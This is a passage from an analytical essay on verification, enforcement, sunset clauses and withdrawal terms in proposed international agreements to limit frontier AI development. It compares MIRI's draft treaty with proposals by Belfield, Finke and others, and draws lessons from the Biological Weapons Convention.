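Promises not to coerce a country by cutting off its AI services would be easier to check, because the customer would notice a cutoff at once. A supplier could promise a year's warning before withdrawing a model from foreign hospitals and banks, so that they had time to find another. The leading state would give up a useful sanction. But Belfield's scheme and MIRI's both rely on withholding chips to enforce their rules, so the promise would need an exception for states that broke the agreement. A weak state would then worry about who decided whether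 it had broken the agreement.

The MIRI draft contains no promise of either kind, and Article XII permits almost the opposite. Given credible evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence, a member may sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres as a last resort. The article forbids annexation and regime change, and requires the attacker to state publicly what would make it stop. Members also agree not to treat such an attack as aggression.

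Scher and colleagues defend this clause by arguing that a single superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. If they are right, the clause protects weak states as well. But the attacker needs no permission, and the Council reviews the attack only afterwards. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. A small state could easily conclude that by joining the treaty it had given up its right to object to being attacked.

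### Inspection that protects secrets

Inspectors first need to know where the chips are. Article V of the MIRI draft requires every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be kept in a declared building. States would have 120 days to list them. The largest data centres are hard to hide, but Scher and colleagues think finding groups of fewer than a hundred chips could be quite difficult.

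The inspectors must then find out what the chips are doing. Article VII suggests using cameras, measuring power use, and repeating some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables between them could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run.

Other methods reveal less. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor doesn't learn what it is computing. The delay can also show whether the chip is roughly where its owner claims. Human inspectors could then check only a few racks for tampering. But Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop monitoring hardware that could withstand a determined government. Until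 then, they want inspectors on site or the chips switched off.

A lagging state would have reason to fear even honest inspection. The inventory of data centres would also be a list of targets, and Scher and colleagues say that concentrating chips makes them easier to disable. A country with only a few large sites would be the most exposed.

The leading state would have more technical secrets to lose. For any training run above 10²² operations, Article IV gives the coalition's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. They may not carry data away, but Article X requires them to pass everything they learn to the United States and China. American companies would therefore have to show their methods to their main competitors.

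MIRI's remedies protect secrets partly by weakening inspections. Article VII allows lighter checks at military and intelligence sites, where a government would be likely to put a secret project. Article X lets members request up to twenty surprise inspections a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours. But the Council must approve each one by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI took as its model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Under MIRI's draft, the two powers would watch each other mainly through their own intelligence services, which would do little to reassure a country without spy satellites.

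### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments could avoid these intrusions by relying on promises, as they did with biological weapons. President Nixon renounced America's biological weapons in 1969, and the 1972 convention banning such weapons included no inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

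The United States had given the Soviet Union about as much reassurance as a state can by disarming first. But Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. Soviet officials were not reassured because they couldn't see that the American programme had really stopped. Outsiders also couldn't see that the Soviet programme had grown. Inspections might have helped with both problems but would not have fully solved them, because the same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons, and a government determined to cheat might have fooled the inspectors.

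Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. According to Belfield, American drug companies lobbied against this because they feared losing trade secrets. The United States rejected the resulting text in 2001. AI companies have similar secrets and would probably make the same objection.

Weak verification is common in arms control. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021, using a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Others provided only for consultation, or for reports that nobody verified. States concluded seventeen agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

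The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and it classifies agreements by their terms, not by whether states obeyed them. Some may have needed no inspectors because violations were easy to see, as with battleships. The figure therefore shows that governments often sign agreements without checks, but not that such agreements work. AI is more like biology than battleships, because much of the work happens inside ordinary civilian buildings.

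### When should the limit end?

A lagging state will want to know whether it is accepting second place for a few years or for good. Finke looked at earlier arms and environmental treaties and found that none set out the conditions under which its purpose would be complete. They mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early. He then graded several possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit.

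| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Respects each state's freedom to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and other preparations have advanced far enough | High | Medium | Medium |

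These grades are one researcher's judgement. The condition rated best, progress in safety, is also the hardest to define, so a state that wanted the limit to continue could always say that progress was insufficient. Counting incidents looks more objective, but Finke warns that someone could cause an incident on purpose to keep the limit in place.

He recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. MIRI's agreement has no end date, and only the Executive Council could amend it.

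The two drafts therefore give bargaining power to different states. If a limit expires unless everyone renews it, a dissatisfied lagging state can demand better terms before it signs. States content with the present order have the advantage if the limit continues until everyone agrees to change it. Under MIRI's draft, China could at least veto changes, but India could not.

A fixed end date would only partly reassure a lagging state, however. Finke notes that companies could spend the last months preparing to race again. If the leader still had sixteen times as much compute when the limit expired, it would quickly pull ahead. A lagging state might therefore want the limit to rise in steps, or a better ratio of chips before the limit expired. The leading state would then have to give up part of the advantage it was counting on having if the agreement failed.

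### A right to leave, with notice

A right to leave eases the fear of being trapped while an outsider or a cheating rival gets ahead. But the notice period has to suit both the state that leaves and the states that stay. Let *B* again be the months a departing state needs to gain a dangerous advantage, and *R* the months the others need to match it. The others are safe if the notice period *N* is longer than *R* − *B*. Now suppose an outsider can build a large data centre in *T* months. A party that wants to be free to respond by the time it opens needs *N* to be shorter than *T*. Both conditions hold only if

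*R* − *B* < *N* < *T*.

If the others need eight months and the departing state four, the notice must be longer than four months. Finke cites twelve months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt data centre, and at that speed a notice period of six or eight months would satisfy everyone. But builders have completed one frontier facility in about four months, and if an outsider could do the same, no notice period would work.

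Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal for this reason, giving priority to concerns about outsiders. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites. A short notice period reassures a nervous state, but it requires every other party to be ready to resume work within months, which rivals may mistake for preparation to break out of the agreement. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he would omit the right to withdraw. Strict chip controls could therefore make the agreement more durable among its members, but they would disadvantage the countries outside it.

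MIRI's Article XV requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and to disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment or place them under coalition control. Even then, the state would remain open to attack under Article XII. These terms would make breakout much slower, but few governments would regard them as a right to leave. Nobody could make the United States or China surrender its data centres, so in practice the clause would bind mainly weaker states.

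Scher and colleagues mention one option that would also bind the stronger state. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's chips. This would avoid a weakness of most of the other terms, which leave a lagging state relying on the leader's goodwill. But each government would be giving its main rival the means to cripple every hospital, bank and ministry that used those chips, and would have to trust that no hacker would find the switch.
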